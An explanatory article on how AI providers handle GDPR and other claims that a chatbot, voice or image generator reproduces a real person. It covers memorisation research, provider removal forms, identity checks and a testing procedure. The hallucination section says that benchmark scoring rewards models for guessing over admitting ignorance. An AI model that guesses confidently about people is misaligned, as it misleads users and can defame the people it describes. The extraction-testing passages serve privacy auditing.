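# How AI providers handle claims that a model reproduces a specific person

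## In what ways can an AI system reproduce a specific person?

Generative AI models produce text, speech and images after training on very large collections of material, much of it from the web and much of it about people. Some of their output concerns real individuals. A chatbot may give out a private person's address or falsely say that someone committed a crime, and an audio product may read text aloud in a voice that a presenter's friends think is his. People who come across such an output can complain to the company behind the product. In the European Union, they can also rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations use information about identifiable people. The company's options for handling a complaint depend on what produced the output, and very different processes can produce the same sentence or voice.

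A claimant is anyone who says that a model's output reproduces them, whether or not they use the product. Hanna, an invented example, is a physiotherapist who read the news on a regional radio station for some years. When she asks a chatbot about herself, it names her home town. An AI summary at the top of a search page lists a fraud conviction, though she has none. Then a colleague sends her a clip from an app that turns articles into audio, and the narrator sounds like her.

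Hanna concludes that three companies trained their models on her data. She may be right, but each case has other possible explanations. The chatbot could have fetched her home town from a web page just before answering, or from a note the product saved when she mentioned it last month. The conviction could be made up, or it could belong to someone else with her name. For the voice, somebody may have uploaded an old broadcast of hers, or the app's maker may have hired an actress who happens to sound like her.

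### The model and the system around it

The model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers called weights. The system is the product around it, including filters, web search, stored documents and memory of the user. A provider develops a model and offers it to others. A deployer builds a product or service on a provider's model. The same company can be both a provider and a deployer.

Claimants see only the system, so they can easily mistake where an answer came from. In its guidance *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), the French data protection authority, CNIL, warns that a person may wrongly believe a model contains data about them when the answer came from a web search or a connected collection of documents. Systems usually draw on such collections through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages that match the question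 and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. According to CNIL, a supplier that built such a collection into its system must handle requests about it, but if a third party added the collection, the person must contact that third party. So if Hanna's chatbot belongs to a former employer and draws on an old staff directory, the model's provider may have nothing to delete.

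### How a language model memorises facts about a person

During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text, and software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. Most of what the model learns this way is general, such as grammar or which surnames are common in which country. But if sentences with Hanna's name and home town appear often enough, the model learns to complete them. This retention of particular training data in the weights, which allows the model to output it, is called memorisation.

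Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies of made-up people to study how models learn facts about individuals. The models first learned overall statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Their accuracy about individuals then stayed near zero for a long period, which lengthened with the number of people in the data. After that, the models began to link names to facts. Drawing on earlier research, the paper describes recall as a series of steps: an early layer combines the parts of the name, middle layers retrieve facts associated with it, and a late layer selects the fact that the sentence calls for.

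The paper compares those middle layers to a key-value database, and for retrieval the comparison is fair. It breaks down when someone wants to find or delete an entry. A database administrator can locate Hanna's row and remove it without touching the next one. In a language model, the weights that carry a fact about Hanna also carry facts about other people. When Zucchet and colleagues trained their models further on new people, recall of the earlier ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, which is not what happens when a clerk adds rows to a table. CNIL traces the difficulty to the training method: each item of data moves the parameters a little over a great many iterations, so its contribution is diffuse, and methods for tracing it are still a research topic. (Whether weights of this kind legally contain personal data is a separate question.)

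*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), summarising the research, lists repetition in the training data among the strongest influences on memorisation, along with the size of the model and the amount of context in the prompt. The most controlled measurements are in *Hubble*, for which Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted invented biographies in the training data of their own models, some of them once and others up to 256 times. After 16 copies, a model with 8 billion weights almost always got a missing personal detail right if the prompt supplied most of the rest of the biography, but it was much less accurate if the prompt gave only the name. Memorisation was weaker when the same number of copies appeared in a training set five times as large, so it depends on how often a fact recurs relative to the rest of the data. In a set of smaller models,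 memorisation of biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end.

Larger models also reproduce more real contact details. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested Pythia, a family of open models from 2023, on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from its training data. They prompted the models with up to 80 tokens of the text that preceded each one. The largest model they tried completed 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest 2.7%. The models reproduced email addresses far more often than phone numbers. These percentages are not a reliable estimate for a commercial chatbot of 2026. Such a model is much larger, which increases memorisation, but it has also trained on much more text, which reduces it, and its provider may have removed contact details before training.

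Hanna's situation also differs from these experiments because she asked a plain question, without giving the model any text to continue. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that the degree of word-for-word memorisation does not necessarily predict whether a fact comes out in answer to an ordinary question. Varied wording in the training data seems to make this more likely. When Wei and colleagues trained a model on reworded versions of the biographies, it did better from the name alone than a model trained on exact copies, at least at high levels of repetition. Many differently worded articles about Hanna may therefore expose her more than one page that other sites copied many times. A single uncopied page could also expose her, since *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists both rare or unique sequences and duplicated ones as factors that can increase memorisation.

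### Fabrications and lucky guesses

Because private people appear rarely in training data, models are likely to fabricate facts about them. In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, models began to make confident, false claims about people absent from their training data at the same time as they began to recall facts about the people in it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical reason why models get personal facts wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, and only one of 365 possible dates is right. For arbitrary facts like this, they argue, the error rate after the first, general stage of training should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the data.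 If 20% of birthdays appear once, we would expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could in principle teach the model to decline. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who optimise for such benchmarks end up with models that guess. This doesn't establish an error rate for a finished product, which may search the web or have been trained not to guess, but it does explain how a model can make an error about a person without having learned it from a false document. Hanna read court reports on air, so her name may appear near the word "fraud" in the station's archive, and a model could connect the two even if no text accuses her.

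Some guesses are correct. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) observes that a model asked to continue the words "please send an email to" will nearly always produce a string formatted as an email address, even when no such address exists. Many employers build addresses from first and last names, so a few of these invented addresses will be real. A home town is easier to guess than a birthday. If Hanna's surname is concentrated in one valley, the largest town there is a good guess. If that guess is right, the model has stated a fact about her without having memorised anything about her.

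### Errors from search and stored documents

A false record can also arise when every source document is accurate. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, lost a concert booking in December 2025 after the organisers read online that he had convictions for sexual offences. Google's AI summary had confused him with another man with the same last name who had a criminal record, according to The Fader's *Musician says Google AI falsely accused him of sexual assault* (2026). MacIsaac said the claims came from online articles about that man, the Canadian radio station CKOM reported. Google amended the results. MacIsaac sued for 1.5 million dollars in February 2026, but the case ended with a notice of discontinuance on 29 July, according to Powless's *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (2026). This account of the error therefore rests on press reports and MacIsaac's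 own explanation.

If the account is right, removing MacIsaac from the model's training data would not have helped, because the error was in matching him to web articles about someone else's real conviction. The fraud conviction attributed to Hanna may come from the same kind of error, in which case she needs the search company to correct the match.

### Copied voices and sound-alikes

A voice generator can imitate someone whose recordings were not in its training data. The provider trains the model on many speakers, and it learns from their differences to handle the words separately from the sound of the voice. When a user uploads a reference sample, often only a few seconds long, an encoder turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the voice. The generator then uses the embedding to turn new text into speech in that voice. Some designs skip the separate embedding and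 treat the sample as the opening of a recording, which the model continues in the same voice.

Image generators can use a photograph in much the same way. An encoder extracts the features of the face, which guide the generator as it turns random noise into a picture. None of these methods changes the model's weights. Deleting Hanna's broadcasts from the training data would therefore not prevent the imitation, because the model learned the general ability from other people's recordings and takes Hanna's voice from the clip. Deleting the clip prevents the imitation only until someone uploads another. The exception is a product that trains briefly on several samples of one person and saves the likeness (a person's recognisable face, body or voice) in a small file of extra weights, which the user or the deployer holds.

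It is also possible that nobody used Hanna's voice. David Greene, a former host of *Morning Edition* on the American public radio network NPR, sued Google in January 2026 over the male voice in NotebookLM, a tool that turns documents into podcasts. Friends and former colleagues had written to ask whether the voice was his. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *He spent decades perfecting his voice* (2026), Google says the voice comes from a paid professional actor, and listeners online have also named other podcasters. The complaint alleges that Google trained the tool on Greene's voice but offers no proof. A technology industry lobbyist suggested to the newspaper that a jury might instead hear a typical presenter's delivery, learned from a large data set, which would make the resemblance a coincidence. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports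 that in October a California judge overruled Google's demurrer, a motion to dismiss a claim as legally insufficient even if its facts are true. The ruling allows the case to continue but does not settle where the voice came from.

### Which remedy can reach which origin

Erasure requests and objections are the GDPR demands that matter most here. In an erasure request, under Article 17, a claimant demands that a controller (the party that decides why and how to process personal data) delete their personal data. In an objection, under Article 21, a claimant cites their particular situation and demands that the controller stop processing their data.

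To comply, a company has a few technical options besides deleting a document or an upload:

- An output filter is a check outside the model's weights that blocks or changes prompts or outputs. The memorised data stay in the model.
- Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen data, without full retraining. Exact methods guarantee the result that training without the data would give, while approximate methods only aim to come close.
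- Retraining means training the model again from the start on data from which the provider has removed the claimant's data, or in which it has corrected them.

| Origin of the output | Who controls it | What could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised training data | The provider, or a deployer that trained the model further | Retraining or unlearning; an output filter can hide the data |
| Fabrication attached to a real name | The provider for the model, the deployer for its product | An output filter; retraining is unreliable, as there may be nothing to remove |
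| Web search or document store | Whoever runs the search or added the documents; the publisher for the page itself | Deleting or correcting the document, or fixing the match; an output filter |
| Photo, clip or text from a user | The user, and the company that accepts and stores the upload | Deleting the upload and the result; a filter on uploads |
| Licensed actor who sounds alike | The company that hired the actor | Replacing the voice; erasure finds no recording of the claimant |
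| Coincidence | The company that offers the product, though it may hold no data on the claimant | An output filter or a different voice |

An output can have more than one source, so fixing one of them may not change what the claimant sees. Suppose Hanna's home town is both in the model's weights and on a club's web page. If the club takes the page down, the chatbot may still name the town because it remains in the weights. If the provider retrains the model but the page stays up, the search function will find the town again.

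Copies of the model add a further difficulty, because a deployer that has adapted an earlier version holds its own weights, along with whatever the original had memorised. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase for such derivatives, which spread down the supply chain with little transparency about who holds them. If Hanna's chatbot runs on one, retraining the provider's model will not change the chatbot's answers until the deployer switches to the new version.

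## How does a person file a claim, and what do providers ask for?

Hanna has to complain to somebody before anyone has worked out where the output came from. The obvious recipient is the company whose product gave her the answer, and the large providers have forms or email addresses for such complaints. Their public instructions mostly concern their own consumer products. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, excludes content that OpenAI handles for business customers. If Hanna saw her home town in an answer from a chatbot that her former employer had built on OpenAI's model, she would probably have to complain to the employer first.

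Without filing a claim, she can check whether the chatbot took her home town from a note it had saved about her and, if so, delete the note. In Google's chatbot Gemini, for example, eligible users can enter "What do you know about me?" to see a summary of what the product remembers, and according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, they can edit or delete it. The rest of her complaint is about the information products give other people, which her account settings don't affect.

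### OpenAI's removal request

OpenAI has published fuller criteria for these claims than Google, Anthropic or xAI. People can use the process in OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* to ask the company to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's responses if they believe it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. They don't need a ChatGPT account, and they don't have to choose between an erasure request and an objection, because OpenAI handles both through the same form.

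The claimant opens OpenAI's Privacy Portal, clicks "Make a Privacy Request" and selects "Remove personal data from ChatGPT responses". The form asks for:

- the personal details that appear in the responses, such as a name, email address or phone number
- links to the specific chats
- detailed reasons for removal
- proof of identity, such as a government-issued ID
- a contact email address

The chat links matter because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. A link lets the reviewer read the exact question and answer and see any web pages that ChatGPT cited. OpenAI also allows non-users to file, but links are harder for them to get. Someone who hears from a friend that ChatGPT calls her a fraudster has to ask the friend to share the chat or try to reproduce the answer herself, which may take several attempts.

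OpenAI then weighs the claimant's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. Some of the nine factors it lists concern the person. OpenAI considers whether the claimant holds a public or professional position and, if so, how closely the information is connected with it. It also considers the harm that the information's continued appearance could do to the claimant's private life, safety or future opportunities. The case for privacy is generally stronger if the claimant was a child when the information first appeared.

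OpenAI also considers whether the information is accurate, how old it is and whether it still reflects the person's situation. Sensitive details, such as those about health or religion, may strengthen the case for removal, particularly if the person never meant to make them public. Information from a public authority or an official register may be of public interest, but OpenAI says this does not justify keeping it available indefinitely. For criminal convictions and allegations, the company may consider whether the answer reflects the outcome of the proceedings and how much time has passed. Finally, it considers the public interest in the information, which includes helping users assess someone's professional services.

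That factor could count against Hanna. A physiotherapist's patients have an interest in knowing about a real fraud conviction, so if OpenAI thought the conviction was genuine, her profession would be a reason to leave it in. If OpenAI accepted that it was false, it would have little reason to refuse removal. The case for removing her home town is less clear. The information is correct, and disclosing it would be harmless for most people, but it might be dangerous if she had moved away from a violent partner. She would have to explain that in her reasons, because a reviewer could not guess it from the chat.

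OpenAI says no single factor is decisive, although one heavily weighted factor may outweigh several others. A claimant can use the list of factors to decide what to write about but not to predict the result, because OpenAI gives no weights or examples of past decisions.

### When the facts are in dispute

Checking accuracy is the weakest part of the process, because OpenAI relies on the information submitted with the request and states that it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". It asks the claimant to explain the error and supply reliable evidence, such as a court decision.

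To disprove the fraud conviction, Hanna may be able to get a certificate from her country's criminal records office. If the model has confused her with a namesake, she could send an article that identifies the other person. Other fabrications are harder to refute. Suppose the chatbot claims that she left the radio station after a quarrel with her editor. No authority can certify that a quarrel did not happen, and if the model made it up, there may be no document about it.

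OpenAI's position is reasonable when two parties disagree, such as a businessman and a newspaper that has accused him of fraud, because a chatbot company is badly placed to decide who is right. The position is less reasonable when the model is the only source of the accusation. In that case, the company could look for any published document that supports the accusation and treat the lack of one as evidence for the claimant. OpenAI's help page does not describe such a check.

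If a request succeeds, the information should no longer appear in ChatGPT's responses. It stays on the websites that published it and in search engines, so OpenAI advises people to contact them separately. People can also ask OpenAI to correct inaccurate output, but OpenAI says in its Europe policy it will consider the request in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism*, a public figure asked OpenAI to correct or delete false information about them. OpenAI refused, arguing that it could not fix the error without also filtering out everything else about the person. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint about the case. OpenAI warned on its removal form at the time that a request did not guarantee removal and that it might not process incomplete forms.

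If OpenAI refuses a request, the person can complain to their data protection authority. According to ConductAtlas, a website that summarises companies' policies, they can also appeal to OpenAI by email.

### Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta

Under laws such as the GDPR, people can object to Google's processing of their data or ask it to correct inaccurate data about them in Gemini's responses. They can file through Google's Help Centre or from within Gemini. To file from within Gemini, users click "More" below the response, then "Report legal issue", and select a reason, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. This is convenient for someone who has the disputed response on the screen, but it doesn't help a person who has only heard about it. Google gives no criteria for its decision and no deadline in the privacy notice.

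Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, has a separate privacy policy for people who do not use its products. In it, the company asks them to get in touch with as much detail as they can, including their name, email address and material such as a screenshot of the response, the prompt or any web addresses the response refers to. A screenshot is easier to obtain than a chat link, since a friend can forward one, but it is easier to fake. The prompt is useful because staff can run it again.

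Anthropic says it does not link personal data in its training material to specific individuals, which limits its ability to find one person's data there. It may also decline a request for a lawful reason, such as a public interest in keeping the information available. If Claude's output contains a factual error about someone, Anthropic promises "a reasonable effort" to correct it but says the complexity of language models may make this impossible.

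xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, has very similar terms. In its privacy addendum for Europe, xAI (2025) lets non-users file through an online privacy portal. It promises "reasonable efforts" to correct inaccurate personal information in Grok's output, with the same caveat that this may not be feasible. It also promises to tell the claimant if it relies on an exemption. xAI notes that some data protection authorities may expect people to use its own complaints process first, so it makes sense to keep a copy of the request and the reply.

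Grok also runs inside the social network X, which further complicates claims. The FAQ from xAI (2025) refers people who use Grok there to X's help centre. A claimant therefore needs to know which site the answer appeared on, and a cropped screenshot may not show that.

Meta has one form for objections to AI training on Facebook and Instagram users' own data and another for personal information from other sources, such as public websites. The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) noted in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that the second form requires more detailed information and supporting documents. That form is also hard to find. Comparitech, a consumer technology website, gives Instagram users directions through several nested privacy pages to a box for concerns about third-party information "related to a response I received" from Meta's AI. The claimant then fills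 in their details and adds any evidence.

This wording makes the form useful only to people who have a problematic response to report, not to someone who merely suspects that Meta trained a model on an old article about her. According to Redact, a privacy software company, the box is the only option on the form, and nobody can use it to ask for deletion. gHacks' *Ask Meta to delete or block your personal data from third-party sources* describes an earlier version of the form that had three options and a free text field. People could open it without a Facebook account.

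For objections in general, Meta asks people to name the purpose they object to and give reasons related to their own situation. A sentence such as "I don't want AI companies to have my data" would probably fail the second requirement. Hanna would do better to write that the answer links her to a crime she did not commit and that her patients look her up before they book.

### Claims about a face or a voice

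Ordinary privacy forms work best for complaints about text. OpenAI, for example, advises people to say whether their complaint concerns a name, email address, phone number or specific web address. None of these describes a voice that sounds like the claimant's, or a picture that shows their face without their name.

Google has a separate complaint form for likenesses. Google says people can use it if someone else has used the Gemini app's image or video functions to create or alter their likeness without their consent. The claimant signs in with a personal Google Account and takes a selfie. Google also runs a liveness check to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera, not a photograph or recording. The claimant then enters their full legal name and country, and uploads one image or a video of 4 to 60 seconds. They can add a web address and a screenshot for context.

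An automated system examines the upload. If it concludes that Google's AI did not create the material, the claimant cannot submit the form. This spares Google complaints about other companies' products, but if the system is wrong, the complaint ends before a human has seen it. Google recommends uploading a video in the most original format available, which may be difficult for a claimant who has only a copy from a group chat.

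Google states that people cannot use the form to request the removal of content, so even a successful complaint may not remove anything. It directs anyone who thinks the material is illegal to its general reporting tools. If Google finds the complaint justified, it may take action such as blocking or restricting the account of the user who made the image. It confirms receipt of the complaint but does not update the claimant on the investigation.

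Hanna could not use the form to submit the audio clip, even if a Google product had made it, because Google does not accept audio files in complaints. CNIL, by contrast, suggests that companies let people submit a file, such as an image or an audio or video recording, to help find them in training data.

People who have given permission for the use of their likeness have a different remedy. Gemini users can record their face and voice to create an avatar and share it with other people, who can use it to generate material. The owner can withdraw this permission at any time. The other person then can't make anything new, but according to Google's notice, the material they have already made will remain.

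The table compares how to file a claim at four of the companies. A company that states no deadline must still answer GDPR requests within one month, which can be extended to three.

| | How to file | Evidence | Open to non-users? | What the company offers | Stated deadline | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Privacy Portal | Chat links, reasons, proof of identity | Yes | Case-by-case review; removal from ChatGPT's responses if successful | None on its help page | Complaint to an authority |
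| Google, Gemini's answers | Help Centre or "Report legal issue" | A reason, then on-screen steps | Not stated | Objection, or correction of inaccurate data | None | Not stated |
| Google, likeness | Likeness complaint form | Selfie, liveness check, one image or video | Only with a personal Google Account | Possible action against the user who made the material | None | Not stated; no status updates |
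| Anthropic | Contacting the company | Response, prompt or web addresses; identity details on request | Yes | Reasonable effort to correct errors | One month, plus up to two | Complaint to an authority |
| xAI | Privacy portal | Identity details on request | Yes | Reasonable efforts to correct errors | As the law requires | Complaint to an authority |

### Proof of identity

OpenAI requires proof of identity from everyone who asks it to remove data from ChatGPT's responses, though it accepts alternatives to a government-issued ID. According to BGR's *Here's How To Delete Your Personal Data From ChatGPT*, OpenAI's portal verifies the person's account and identity before showing them the types of request. Anthropic and xAI say only that they may ask for identifying information after they receive a request.

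CNIL would allow companies to demand identity documents less often, only when they have reasonable doubts about whether the data belong to the applicant. This guidance concerns training data, so it does not directly cover complaints about a chatbot's answers. CNIL's example for language models is a developer that asks the claimant for the prompts that seem to reveal memorised data, and it does not mention identity documents.

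OpenAI's blanket requirement is hard to reconcile with CNIL's test. OpenAI could argue that it has reasonable doubts about every non-user, since the request comes from an unfamiliar email address. That is plausible for many claims, but less convincing when the person has already logged in to an account or their evidence confirms their identity. If ChatGPT gives out Hanna's private email address and she writes to OpenAI from that address, a copy of her passport adds very little. A company that applied CNIL's test would read the request first and ask for a document only if it had a doubt that the document could resolve.

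An identity document often can't settle which person a chatbot's answer describes. A passport proves Hanna's name and date of birth, but the answer may be about someone else with the same name. A namesake could honestly pass the identity check and still have information about the wrong person removed. To avoid such mix-ups, CNIL recommends telling people in advance what additional information would help identify them, and it mentions pseudonyms such as online usernames. In Hanna's case, a link to the radio station's old staff page would connect her to the chatbot's answer better than a passport would.

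Google's selfie check makes the right comparison, between the claimant and the person in the image. But people who are upset about a fake picture of their face have to give Google a real one, and they must live in a region where Google offers the check.

Asking for identity documents creates another privacy risk, because a claimant who thinks a company has too much information about her must then send it a copy of her ID. CNIL says that companies may use such additional information only to handle the request. Outside firms may also be involved, since OpenAI uses service providers to help verify age and identity. OpenAI also keeps a record of each erasure request so it can later verify that it complied.

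### Impostors and representatives

The main argument for checking identity is that someone else might file in the claimant's name. The danger is greatest with access requests, in which a person asks a company for a copy of the data it holds about them. In a 2019 test, James Pavur, then a doctoral student at Oxford, sent such requests in Casey Knerr's name, with her permission, and some companies gave him her data.

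An impostor who files a removal request receives no data but can get information about another person removed. A rival clinic could pose as Hanna and ask OpenAI to remove her name and place of work. If it succeeded, patients who asked ChatGPT to recommend a local physiotherapist might no longer hear about her. She could take months to notice, because a missing recommendation is much harder to spot than a false accusation.

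The rival would still need chat links and a persuasive reason, and OpenAI could lift the block once the real Hanna complained. But a company can't take back personal data it has sent to a stranger, which is a good reason to demand stronger proof for access than for removal. Providers could also notify the person named in a removal request, using contact details from an independent source such as the clinic's website. That would catch some impostors without requiring an ID from everyone.

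OpenAI and Anthropic both allow a representative, who could be a parent or lawyer, to file a claim on someone's behalf. OpenAI may ask for documents confirming that the representative is legally authorised. ConductAtlas describes this requirement as signed written permission. Anthropic requires evidence that the representative is entitled to act.

Google's likeness form does not work well for representatives. The claimant must be at least 18 and must take the selfie, and a lawyer's face will not match the face in the video. The parent of a 15-year-old who appears in a generated image would have the same problem and would have to use Google's general reporting tools, even though children have some of the strongest cases for quick action.

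An identity check can also delay a response. Where the GDPR applies, Anthropic commits to responding within a month of receiving a "verifiable request", so the month may not start until the claimant has supplied everything the company needs to confirm her identity. It is therefore sensible for her to include in her first request evidence that connects her to the output, and to ask the company to explain any doubt about her identity before she sends a copy of her passport.

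### How many requests succeed?

OpenAI, Google and xAI publish figures on privacy requests in reports about Californian privacy rights. None gives separate figures for requests to remove or correct information in a chatbot's answers, so the success rate for claims like Hanna's is unknown.

| | Deletion requests | Refused | Correction requests | Refused | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
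| OpenAI, worldwide, 2024 | 751,976 | 12,728 | 76,626 | 1,066 | Under 72 hours |
| Google, direct requests from Californians, 2025 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 42 days for deletion |
| xAI, direct requests from Californians, 2025 | 65 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 day for deletion |

OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) shows that the company refused only 1.7% of deletion requests and 1.4% of correction requests. These low rates may not apply to claims that require weighing a person's privacy against the public interest. The report covers requests from users, and the only reason for refusal that OpenAI mentions is that it could not verify the account. Most of the deletions were probably people closing accounts or clearing their data, which software can do without that kind of judgment. An average response time of less than three days also suggests routine processing.

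The 76,626 correction requests are harder to interpret because OpenAI gives no breakdown. Some may have come from people ChatGPT had described falsely, and others from users who wanted to change a detail in their own account. OpenAI reports that it completed 75,560 of the requests "in whole or in part", but it is unlikely to have corrected tens of thousands of individual statements in its models' output, given what it told the public figure in the noyb case.

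The other two companies' reports contain almost nothing on the kind of claim Hanna would make. The 16 deletion requests in Google's *California Privacy Rights Report* cover all of Google's services, and the report also counts about 60.9 million uses of an automated tool for deleting account activity. Google also received 520 requests from Californians who wanted to know what data it held. It refused one and took 14 days on average to respond. xAI received 20 such requests and completed them all.

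## How can a provider find out where a statement about a person came from?

Suppose Hanna has complained to the chatbot's provider about two statements: her home town, which is correct, and the fraud conviction, which the chatbot has since repeated. The reviewer has her chat links and a certificate that she has no convictions. None of this shows how the product arrived at its answers, but the provider can run its own model as often as it likes and may still hold the training data. CNIL recommends that developers of generative AI set up an internal procedure for querying the model, for example with a list of carefully selected prompts, to check whether it has retained data about the person. CNIL leaves the choice of prompts and the number of repetitions to the developer. A workable procedure has five steps:

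1. Enter the claimant's prompt again in the same product.
2. Repeat it in a fresh session with web search, stored documents and user memory off.
3. Ask for the same information in other words.
4. Ask the same questions about people who don't exist.
5. Search the training data, if the provider still has them.

### Reproducing the answer

First, the reviewer needs the model version and settings that Hanna had, and should read the prompt before running it. If a friend asked "Is it true that Hanna was convicted of fraud?", the chatbot may have taken the accusation from the question. If a neutral prompt produces the statement again, the complaint is confirmed. If it doesn't, the statement may be rare, or the product may have changed since.

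The second step tests whether the statement came from the model or from the system around it. If the home town appears with search on and never with search off, it probably came from a web page, and the reviewer can confirm this by switching the components back on one at a time. If it still appears with everything off, it came from the model, either from memory or as a guess.

Refusals need a separate count because a model that declines to discuss private people may still hold data about them. If it refuses 300 times, that doesn't show it has no data to give out.

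### How many runs are enough?

A chatbot's answers vary because it usually picks each token partly at random. If a statement appears in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of missing it in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a statement that appears in 3% of runs, 99 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.97⁹⁹ is about 0.049. A reviewer who does only ten runs has about a three in four chance of never seeing it.

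The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate when the statement never appears. If the reviewer sees no mention of a conviction in 300 runs, the rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence, because a rate of 1% would produce no mentions in 300 runs only about 5% of the time. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs.

A rate below 1% can still matter. If a conviction appears in 0.5% of answers, there is a 22% chance that it will not appear in any of the 300 runs. But if a thousand prospective patients ask about Hanna, about five of them will read that she is a fraudster.

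The calculation assumes that each run starts in a new session, since earlier answers in a chat become part of the prompt. It also assumes that the reviewer keeps the product's normal temperature, the setting that controls randomness. At a temperature of zero, the model will give nearly the same answer every time, so repeated runs will add almost no information.

Most importantly, the limit holds only for the prompts the reviewer used. If 300 runs are spread evenly over ten wordings, the average rate is still below about 1%. But each wording has had only 30 runs, so any one of them could produce the statement almost 10% of the time.

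The limit also holds only for the version tested. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, asked models for the email addresses of 200 employees of Enron, a US energy company whose emails are public. They excluded addresses that follow a standard pattern, such as firstname.lastname. Over repeated attempts, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 15.5% of the addresses correctly. The researchers then trained it further on general factual questions that contained no email addresses or other private data, and the figure rose to 37.0%.

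The models never produced the addresses the researchers had invented for 100 fictional employees, so better guessing is an unlikely explanation. The experiment covers one kind of data from one collection, and results may differ for home towns or convictions. Still, it shows that an update unrelated to Hanna could reveal information that the old version contained but did not output. A provider that tells her "we found nothing" should name the version it tested and repeat the test after a major update.

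### Changing the wording

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on wording. It introduces WikiMem, a benchmark with over 5,000 sentence templates for 243 kinds of personal fact, taken from the public database Wikidata. Staufer tested 15 open models on 200 people, half of them well known and half less so, using five facts about each person: occupation, language, place of birth, gender and citizenship.

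For each fact, Staufer wrote the same sentence in 11 ways and filled it with the true value and 100 wrong ones, such as "nurse" or "carpenter" for someone's occupation. The model's negative log-likelihood, *N*, measures how improbable the model finds each completed sentence. A low *N* could simply mean that the value is common, or that it suits the sound of the name, so Staufer corrects for both:

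score = [*N*(anyone) − *N*(person)] − [*N*(anyone) − *N*(similar names)]

Here "anyone" stands for a sentence about "this person", and the last term is an average over scrambled names, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". Staufer uses equal weights, so the two "anyone" terms cancel and the score is how much more probable the value is after the real name than after the scrambled ones. If the true value gets the highest score, the model counts as having memorised the fact for that wording. A scrambled first name gives fewer clues to gender than the real one, so the correction probably doesn't remove all guessing from names.

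Llama 3.1 8B had memorised 38.8% of the facts about well-known people and 22.4% of those about lesser-known people on a strict count, which required the model to be consistent across wordings. On a lenient count, which required only one successful wording, the rate for well-known people was above 80% for every kind of fact. Staufer suggests that the lenient count may be the legally relevant one, since what matters under the GDPR is what someone could retrieve by reasonably likely means. Because results depend so much on wording, one failed prompt gives a reviewer only very weak evidence that the model has no data on Hanna. But the percentages may be too high for her, because even the lesser-known people in the study had Wikidata entries.

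The reviewer should try prompts with only Hanna's name and prompts that also give background about her, because studies disagree on whether background helps the model recall facts. Staufer found that adding up to four true facts about a person lowered the memorisation rate in every model. Wei and colleagues found the reverse with their planted biographies, where models did far better if the prompt supplied most of the text. The results may differ because Wei and colleagues' prompts repeated the training text, while Staufer's extra facts were newly written sentences.

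A statement about a person can also come from hints in the prompt. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three multilingual models in 32 languages on contact details from the models' training data. They measured the longest stretch of characters that each email address or phone number shared with the prompt. On average, that stretch covered 90% of an email address when the largest model completed it correctly and 50% when it failed. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a nearly identical number in the prompt, such as a fax line that differed by a digit or two. When the researchers excluded prompts with such hints, correct answers fell to almost zero.

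Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overestimated leakage. They are probably right about tests that supply a name and count "firstname.lastname" as a memorised email address. But their largest model had 13 billion weights, and Zhang and Mireshghallah got real addresses out of a much larger one after removing the guessable ones. Whether or not the earlier studies overestimated leakage, a reviewer checking Hanna's complaint about her phone number shouldn't include the clinic's number in the prompts.

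### Invented names

A statement that still appears when the prompt is reworded may have nothing to do with Hanna. To check, the reviewer replaces her name with invented ones and keeps the rest of the prompt, including her profession and region. Many names are better than one, because a single name may have its own associations.

Suppose the conviction appears in 9 of 300 runs about Hanna. If it appears about as often for invented physiotherapists who used to read the news, the model is fabricating it and her name makes no difference. If it never appears in 300 runs with invented names, chance is a poor explanation, because with equal rates all nine cases would involve Hanna only about once in 500 tests. In that case her name matters, but the reviewer still doesn't know why. The model may have learned about a namesake's conviction, or it may connect her name with fraud because she read court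 reports on air. To test the claim about her home town, the reviewer should give some of the invented people her surname. If the model places them in the same valley, it is inferring the town from the surname.

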